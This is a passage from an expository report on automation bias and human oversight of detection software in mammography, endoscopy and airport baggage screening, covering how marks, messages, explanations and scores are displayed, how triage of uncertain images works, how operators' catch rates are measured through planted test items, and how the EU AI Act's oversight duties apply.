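One objection to late marks is that people who expect them may search less carefully at first. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks later covered less of the image than people who had no software. Kunar thinks the lower miss rate with late boxes counts against this objection. But the experiment compared late boxes only with early ones, so the students may have searched less carefully than they would have without boxes and still done better than with early boxes.

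Leaving the choice to the operator worked badly. In a separate experiment by Kunar, students decided after each answer whether to see the box, and asked for it on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the box appeared automatically (32% against 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). They were not significantly more likely to ask for the box when the image contained a cancer, so they seem to have had little idea when they needed help.

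Professionals may use optional advice more than students do. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists could press a button to see an assistant's suggestions, and they did so for 84% of mammograms. They spent over a minute on each image, whereas Kunar's students hurried through a thousand images.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes earlier experiments by Drew and colleagues, who hid the marks more thoroughly. Students searched for a T among Ls. When the marks were visible from the start, students were much less likely to find a T that the software had missed, especially if only 10% of images contained a T. A second group of 31 students saw the software's finding for a spot only after clicking on it, and the software's misses no longer affected their performance. They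 did slightly better than without software when targets were rare, but not when half the images contained one.

In this design, every image is unmarked at first, so the operator can't treat the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing is there. But the software can give information only about spots the operator has already noticed, so it can correct a recognition or decision error but not a search error. Kunar also notes that Drew and colleagues rewarded good results with points, which may have encouraged students to consult the software more than they otherwise would have.

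Even professionals who commit to an answer first can give it up for wrong advice, as Pesapane's radiologists sometimes did. People who decide first may also become complacent when the machine confirms their view, Romeo and Conti (2025) warn in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then saw the software's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. Some of these changes may have come from looking twice, since no group reread the images without software. If the software and the trainees tend to make the same errors, agreement makes the trainees more confident than they should be.

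### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"

A designer can also replace marks with a written message beside the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four versions in separate experiments with 152 volunteers from a university panel. Each volunteer judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 healthy ones. In two experiments, only flagged images had a message, which read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In the other two, unflagged images also had a message, which read either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

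People missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on flagged images only. False alarms did not differ between the four versions. Patterson and Kunar still found over-reliance, which they measured as the gap in errors between flagged and unflagged images. For misses, this gap was larger with the definite wording than with the hedged wording, and larger when every image had a message than when only flagged images did.

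The definite wording led to more over-reliance and, in one version, the fewest misses. Both can happen because the gap used to measure over-reliance also widens when people make better use of correct alarms, even if they do no worse on the cancers that the software missed. A hospital that chose its wording by the size of the gap could therefore miss more cancers.

The most successful wording, "Cancer Present", was badly overstated, since only 20 of the 110 images with that label (18%) showed a cancer. "Cancer Likely" was overstated too. The volunteers had little chance to find this out, because they got no feedback during the main task, which took about half an hour including practice. Radiologists would see the results of follow-up tests and might soon discount the message. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's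 acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. The advantage of firm wording could therefore wear off with use.

Hedging every alarm is not a good alternative. The same paper describes research in which hedged answers from an AI lowered people's confidence and made them less likely to accept the answers, without making their decisions more accurate. Like a general warning or a stated accuracy, wording that is the same for every alarm can't help people distinguish true alarms from false ones.

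Messages on unflagged images seem to be harmful. In Patterson and Kunar's study, people missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only flagged images did, even though "Cancer Absent" was correct for 180 of 190 images. An airport might do better to leave unflagged bags without a message instead of displaying "no threat detected". Patterson and Kunar did not test anyone without software, so their results can't show whether even the best version would have helped.

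### Explaining the alarm

An explanation differs from one alarm to the next, so it could help an operator tell true alarms from false ones. In one experiment, 220 American doctors, including 132 radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with a simulated assistant. The doctors looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. Some doctors saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the assistant's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

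| | Box on the region | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

With boxes rather than examples, the doctors made better use of correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They also accepted the assistant's diagnosis faster, whether it was right or wrong. Wrong advice comes with a box too, so a box may make advice look better supported than it is. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it does not show that boxes are better than no explanation.

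*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) did include such a group. All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 for each image, and half also saw a coloured heatmap of the image areas behind the score. In one experiment, 48 workers in a Siemens factory inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, and in another, 113 American radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. The table gives results with the score alone, then with the heatmap added. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

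| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% → 93.0% | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| Good boards or healthy patients wrongly reported | 5% → under 1% | 32% → 23% |

The heatmap helped the factory workers whether the machine was right or wrong. With it, radiologists followed more of the machine's correct outputs but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. The tasks differ in how easily a person can tell whether the machine is right by looking at the coloured area. A worker who knows the product can see whether a component is missing from a circuit board, but a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous however long the radiologist looks at it.

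Expertise does not seem to explain the difference. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people online, the heatmap improved their accuracy almost as much as it had improved the workers'. But the software's published accuracy implies only about five wrong outputs in each experiment, so the figures for wrong outputs depend heavily on those few images.

In the mammography pilot by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. Some radiologists had only the assistant's suggestion, some also had a heatmap, and some had a heatmap and a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the suggestion. They graded each breast on the BI-RADS scale, and the suggestion was deliberately wrong for 8 of 30 breasts. They chose the correct grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They opened the heatmap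 in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, so flaws in explanation software can't be why they failed to help.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In their view, effort spent on checking does help. They cite an experiment on choosing food ingredients in which features that made people think before accepting advice reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although people liked these features less. They also cite maze-solving research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they were easy to use and the task was hard. This fits the circuit board case, where the heatmap led workers to a spot they could quickly verify.

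Operators' own preferences are therefore a poor guide. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-rays, radiologists named heatmaps and confidence levels as the most essential features. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence". But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people working alone were right only 37% of the time, explanations made them more confident but no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

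### When is a score worth showing?

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of the patches with a score of 0.8 contain a target. Developers can correct a miscalibrated score by comparing it with the true answers on a set of labelled images and adjusting the scale. This usually leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged, so it doesn't make the machine better at telling targets from harmless objects. For example, if 2% of patches contained a target, a machine that gave every patch a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the operator tell which patches contain one.

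Calibration also depends on how common targets are. If targets and harmless objects look the same in two sets of images, and only the prevalence differs, then:

odds in the new set = odds in the old set × (odds of a target in the new set before looking / odds in the old set before looking)

Suppose a developer calibrates mammography software on a set in which half the women have cancer. A score of 0.8 then means the odds of cancer are 4 to 1. In a population where 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, the odds for the same image are 4 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.02, which is a probability of about 2%. A radiologist who read the score as an 80% chance of cancer would overestimate the risk fortyfold.

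Accurate scores can mislead in the other direction. A 2% chance of cancer may look negligible on a screen, even though it is four times the average in this population and may well justify another test. The low scores in Taib's study may have reassured radiologists in this way. A display could avoid the problem by showing the threshold for action next to the score, but none of these experiments tested that.

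Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if the operator can improve on the machine's answers in the doubtful cases. If the machine is right on 60% of those cases, an operator who is right on 80% of them should take over, but one who is also right on 60% gains nothing by doing so. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which people accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations than the low-confidence ones, as they should, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

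The same overlap appears in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners wrongly changed their decisions in 16.4% of cases after incorrect output from the AI. They tended to be less confident in these cases, and the AI's own assessment was often unstable. Showing this instability might have stopped some examiners from giving up a correct answer, but it wouldn't have given the others the right one. The researchers suggest showing a probability but did not test it.

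*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people's decisions and found a more favourable result. When people could see the AI's confidence, they agreed with it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions from the AI had a similar effect, while visual explanations brought no significant improvement. Whether confidence scores help probably depends on how much knowledge the person has that the machine lacks.

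People can also learn to correct for a badly calibrated score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was and predicted whether its answer was right. Over repeated trials, they learned to adjust for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was more often wrong when it was more confident. But operators at work seldom hear about the targets that everyone missed, so screeners might learn how reliable high scores are without ever learning how reliable low ones are.

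### Sending only the uncertain images to people

The machine can use its uncertainty to decide which images the operator sees, instead of showing that uncertainty to the operator. When its confidence is high, it clears the images it classifies as harmless and pulls out those it classifies as containing a target. It refers the rest to the operator. An invented example with 10,000 images and 100 targets shows how this works.

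| | Images | Targets | Share with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the machine | 8,900 | 4 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Referred to an operator | 900 | 20 | about 1 in 45 |
| Pulled out by the machine | 200 | 76 | about 1 in 3 |

Suppose that a physical search finds all 76 targets in the images that the machine pulls out. An operator who finds 80% of the referred targets adds 16, for a total of 92. A perfect operator would bring the total to 96, and one who found only half the referred targets would bring it to 86. No operator can do better than 96, because nobody looks at the other four. In general, with A for the targets that the machine pulls out, R for those it refers, and s for the share of referred targets that the operator finds:

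targets found = A + sR, and at most A + R

At 15 seconds per image, the operator can check the referred images in less than 4 hours. The scheme saves the other 37 hours it would take to check the cleared ones. If the operator checked those too and found half of their targets, that would add two more targets.

The airport could raise the ceiling by clearing fewer images. If it referred another 2,000, containing two of the four remaining targets, the ceiling would rise to 98. But the share of referred images with a target would drop from 1 in 45 to about 1 in 130, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. If the operator's detection rate fell from 80% to 70%, the total caught would be about 91, slightly lower than before despite the higher ceiling.

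The example also assumes that the operator finds 80% of the targets the machine is unsure about. That is optimistic if people and machines have trouble with the same images.

Confident errors are the main danger. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a single score p, read as a probability, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is highest, at 1, when the score is 0.5, and falls to about 0.08 when the score is 0.01. It therefore rates a knife and an empty bag as equally certain if both score 0.01. If smugglers began to use a weapon unlike anything in the training images, the machine might clear it with low measured uncertainty. Adding ten such weapons to the example would leave the total at 92, now out of 110, and better operators would make no difference to those ten.

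Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a scheme of this kind on 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The software estimated the likelihood of cancer in each examination and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the software cleared or recalled the woman by itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. With the best measure of uncertainty, based on entropy, the scheme detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000. Healthcare in Europe describes both rates as similar to ordinary double reading. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, as *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports, so the saving was much smaller than in the invented example.

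The study was retrospective, so radiologists did not work through a list of only uncertain cases, and nobody knows whether they would find such a list more absorbing or more tiring. The software was more accurate on the examinations it was certain about than on the others. The scheme can't work without this, but the software could still miss something on an examination it was certain about.

Uncertain cases also need a rule for when the radiologist and the software disagree. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several rules in a retrospective study. With a union rule, in which a report from either one counts, sensitivity was 83.9%, compared with 54.8% for radiologists without software. Specificity also rose, from 83.6% to 91.1%. But a union rule can only add to the radiologist's reports, so it can't by itself have reduced false alarms. The software must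 also have changed the decisions in some other way, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule.

Verboom and colleagues, quoted in AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications*, suggest a more cautious scheme. The software would decide alone only when the estimated risk was low and the certainty high, and radiologists would read all other mammograms. They could then correct false alarms that the software raised with high certainty, but they would still not see the cancers it missed with high certainty.

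## How can an organisation tell whether its operators catch the machine's errors, and keep them able to?

The easiest figures to collect are how often operators are right and how often they overrule the machine, but neither figure shows how many of the machine's misses the operators catch.

Overall accuracy can hide a loss on one kind of error behind a gain on another. In Taib's mammography pilot, operators using the software found fewer of the 14 cancers it had missed but cleared more of the 14 healthy women it had wrongly marked. If the medians that Hall reports were averages, operators were right on about 13 of the 28 examinations without the software and 11 with it. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see two more errors, but not that its operators were missing four or five more cancers and recalling two or three fewer healthy women.

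Accuracy is even less informative when targets are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images contain targets and the earlier detector finds 75% of those targets, an operator who never looked at the unmarked images would still be right on 99.97% of them.

Override counts mostly reflect false alarms. The same detector would raise about 900 false alarms and miss two or three targets. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would override the machine more than 900 times and catch none of its misses, while catching every miss would add only two or three overrides.

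The organisation needs the catch rate:

catch rate = machine misses that operators report / all machine misses

Operators could catch 100% of the machine's misses by reporting every image, so the organisation also has to record how many false alarms they dismiss and how often they report a target on a clean, unmarked image. It also needs to measure how well they do on comparable images without the assistant. Suppose operators catch 40% of the machine's misses. If they find 40% of the same targets with the assistant switched off, the images are hard, and training or a second X-ray view might help. If they find 70%, they have the skill but don't use it fully when the machine marks nothing.

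Daily work doesn't reveal how many targets the machine missed, because nobody learns about most of the targets that the operators missed too. The organisation therefore has to plant targets. Gan and Gan point out that software testers deliberately plant faults in the same way, and that planted errors only measure how well people detect errors of that kind. For example, a screener who finds planted knives may still miss bombs.

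### Threat image projection

Airports have the most developed system for planting targets. Threat image projection inserts an item from a library of stored images at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an item. If so, the screener inspects the image again without the item. If not, the bag goes for a search. The system records each inserted item as a hit or a miss. Airports insert an item into about 1–4% of bag images, which should also counteract the low-prevalence effect.

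Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how much one can learn about a screener from the resulting scores. They analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system inserted an item into 2.9% of bags, using two libraries of about 1,000 images each.

Inserted items vary in difficulty, so a screener with a low score may just have been unlucky. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. To estimate it, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results into random halves and checked how well the two hit rates agreed. If a given number of insertions has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of k times as many:

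reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

On average, a screener had to see 125 inserted items before their score reached a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, required 214 items, and 0.9 required 481. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

The number needed for 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189 over the four years. As the average hit rate rose, most screeners ended up near the top of the scale, where scores no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images in the library. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

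The researchers tested whether the scores predict detection of real threats by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose hit rate on inserted items was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would mean a success rate of about 85%. So the scores help predict detection of real threats, but a screener who finds 90% of inserted items should not be expected to find 90% of real ones, because hit rates were lower in the covert tests. Covert tests can't replace the scores, because each screener had only two or three in four years.

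The scanners in this study had no automated explosives detection, so the results support threat image projection as a measure of unaided performance. Nobody has yet shown that the scores predict how well screeners catch a machine's misses.

The researchers could not calculate false-alarm rates either. The system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. A high hit rate could therefore come from good detection or from a habit of rejecting many bags. An airport can avoid this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, some with a threat and some without.

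Even with false alarms, d′ can mislead. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, recommends a related measure, dₐ. In X-ray images, the strength of the evidence varies more between bags with a target than between clean bags, whereas d′ assumes that it varies equally. With s for the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, about 0.6 for baggage images:

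dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a screener goes from finding 85% of targets with 10% false alarms to finding 75% with 3%. The screener has only become less willing to report a target, so dₐ stays at 2.2, but d′ rises from 2.3 to 2.6. The same shift can happen when an assistant flags nothing, so an airport that relied on d′ might conclude that a screener had improved when they had started to miss more targets.

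### Inserted items that look fake

Screeners sometimes notice an inserted item because it looks wrong. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lies flat. In an earlier study, screeners rated about one in six inserted images as having such an artefact. The share was 7% for items in bags and 45% for items among loose things in trays.

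*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much this helps. In the study, 83 screeners searched images from a set of 600. Each image contained the inserted item for some screeners but not for others. Items at an odd angle were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through another object were not. According to the researchers' model, removing the odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

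The effect on the average score is therefore small. Screeners who learn to look for artefacts could still do worse on real threats, which have none. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend inserting items into moderately full bags, where artefacts are rarer. An airport that did only this would no longer test how well its screeners search trays of loose items.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through this system may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no inserted item. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

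### Targets that the assistant leaves unmarked

To measure how often screeners catch the assistant's misses, an airport has to insert test items that the assistant leaves unmarked. If the assistant puts a red frame around an inserted bomb, the test shows whether the screener upholds a true alarm, but not whether the screener would have found the bomb without the frame.

To test its operators, an organisation can run the detector on each finished image and select the ones where it misses the item. This is better than hiding the frames on randomly chosen items, which would probably overstate how well operators catch the machine's errors. Items that the machine really misses, such as knives seen end-on, tend to be hard for people too. Running the detector first isn't necessary for items it was never built to find, such as knives for an explosives detector.

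The test also makes unmarked images more likely to contain a target. With 10 real targets in 10,000 images, about 1 in 3,600 unmarked images contains one. If the airport adds 100 unmarked test items, that rises to about 1 in 90. Screeners who get feedback will learn to be more suspicious of unmarked bags, so they will catch more of the machine's misses than they would without the test. The extra suspicion also helps them find real threats, as long as the insertions continue and screeners can't tell inserted items from real ones.

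A hospital can collect examinations in which its own software missed a cancer that doctors later diagnosed. It could slip these into routine work, as Evans and colleagues did with their test cases. A separate test session with many cancers would be easier to organise, but radiologists would probably miss a smaller share of them there than in the clinic, as they did in Evans's study. A colonoscopy clinic could use recorded video, which would test whether endoscopists recognise a polyp but not whether they move the camera to where they can see it.

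### How many test items?

A catch rate based on a handful of items is mostly luck. With p for the expected catch rate and w for the acceptable margin of error on either side, the number of unmarked test items for a 95% confidence interval is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

If the organisation has no idea what the rate is, it should use p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points:

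n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96

The table shows what this means if one image in a hundred contains an unmarked test item and an operator spends 15 seconds on each image.

| Margin of error | Unmarked test items | Images | Hours of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 43 | 4,300 | 18 |
| 10 points | 96 | 9,600 | 40 |
| 5 points | 384 | 38,400 | 160 |

Comparing two periods takes more items than measuring one. If an airport measures a screener's catch rate twice with 96 items each time, the margin for the difference is about 14 points, so the airport could easily miss a fall from 55% to 45%. Pooling results gives a figure for the whole team much sooner. Twenty screeners who each see five unmarked items provide 100 results, though five are far too few to estimate any one screener's catch rate. The margin for the pooled figure is somewhat wider than the formula gives, because results from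 the same person tend to be alike.

A better detector makes the test harder to run because it leaves fewer items unmarked. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average screener saw 345 inserted items in half a year. A detector that marked 75% of them would leave about 86 unmarked, so the screener's catch rate on unmarked items would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A detector that marked 95% would leave about 17, and the margin would grow to about 24 points. The airport would then have to choose items that the detector misses, since random insertion would produce too few.

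Gan and Gan also propose scoring the machine alone on the same images. In their model, the d′² values of operator and machine add up if their evidence is independent and the operator uses all of it. In the Swedish mammography study, d′ was about 1.3 for radiologists without the software, 1.8 with it, and 2.2 for the software alone. The software added about 1.5 to the radiologists' d′², when under the model it could have added nearly 5. The radiologists may have ignored useful information or deferred to the software when they knew better, or the software may have picked up the same evidence they did, but the gap doesn't show which.

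### Practice and re-testing

The most direct way to maintain unaided skill is to have operators work regularly without the assistant. The evidence on whether this is enough is mixed, since the Japanese and the Polish endoscopists both alternated between working with and without the assistant, but only the Polish endoscopists' skill seems to have declined. Patients or passengers also lose the assistant's help while it is off. If operators instead commit to an answer before the assistant's marks appear, they practise on every image and the machine still checks each one, although they may search less carefully when they know that marks are coming.

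Simulation can give operators feedback on their misses, which they seldom get in ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. To practise catching the machine's misses, operators would need simulations in which the assistant is on and sometimes fails to mark a target.

The organisation also has to test again when the software or equipment changes. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. Clauser advises every institution to evaluate its software regularly on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

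A hospital has to test which cancers its software misses before it can test whether its radiologists catch them. An update changes which cancers these are. The new version may mark some of the cancers in the old test set and miss others that the old version found, so the hospital has to select new test cases before it measures the radiologists' catch rate again.

Nuclear power and aviation have had practice rules for longer. The American rules in the table are from Gan and Gan.

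| | Required practice | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators (US) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | 40 hours of supervised work before returning |
| Airline pilots (US) | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | May not serve on flights |
| Baggage screeners (EU) | Six hours of image training and testing every six months | Extra training if the hit rate on inserted items is too low |

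Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, if necessary on a simulator.

The EU's 20-minute limit on image inspection caps continuous work to prevent fatigue, whereas the rules for reactor operators and pilots set a minimum amount of practice to preserve skill. A screener could follow this limit for years and never inspect a bag without the assistant. Buser's thesis suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, since screeners' performance held up well beyond 20 minutes in most conditions.

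Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to other kinds of checking. Operators would do a minimum amount of unaided work and take a regular unaided test, and anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision before returning. The organisation would base the minimum on the detection rate it wants to preserve instead of on hours. It would also have to record how much practice operators get. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency lacked a good way to tell how often they did.

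Only some of these measures have support from research on people who inspect images. Training on images is associated with better detection, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Quotas for unaided work, yearly tests and supervised returns are borrowed from control rooms and cockpits. Pilots who have practised recently tend to fly better manually, but a hospital can't work out from this how many mammograms a radiologist should read without software. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves the catch rate over several years of work with an assistant.

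### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems work. They must also keep each system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check what the software had marked if a missed cancer came to light a year or two later.

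Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the machine's misses operators catch. Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how operators should stay competent once AI does the routine work. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments with warnings support this concern, since telling people that the machine errs did not measurably help them find what it had left unmarked.

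As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

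Software that marks tumours or polyps belongs to the second group. The law on medical devices is in Section A of Annex I (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Articles 14 and 26 will both apply to such software if it needs an outside conformity assessment, as diagnostic software generally does. Where the law on medical devices gives equal protection, the Commission can limit the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. Products on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

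The rules for medical software could still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the list in Annex I, and the UK Government expects the EU to adopt the proposal in the second quarter of 2027. If the final law moved medical devices to Section B of the list, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly.

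Airport security equipment is already in Section B. Under *Article 102*, the EU only has to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules for approving and using such equipment. This duty does not extend to Article 26, because that article is in a different part of the Act. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

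Organisations that use AI must help their staff develop AI literacy, a more general duty that has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus made clear that they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, so an airport could comply by running a course without testing whether its screeners find a knife that the software has missed.
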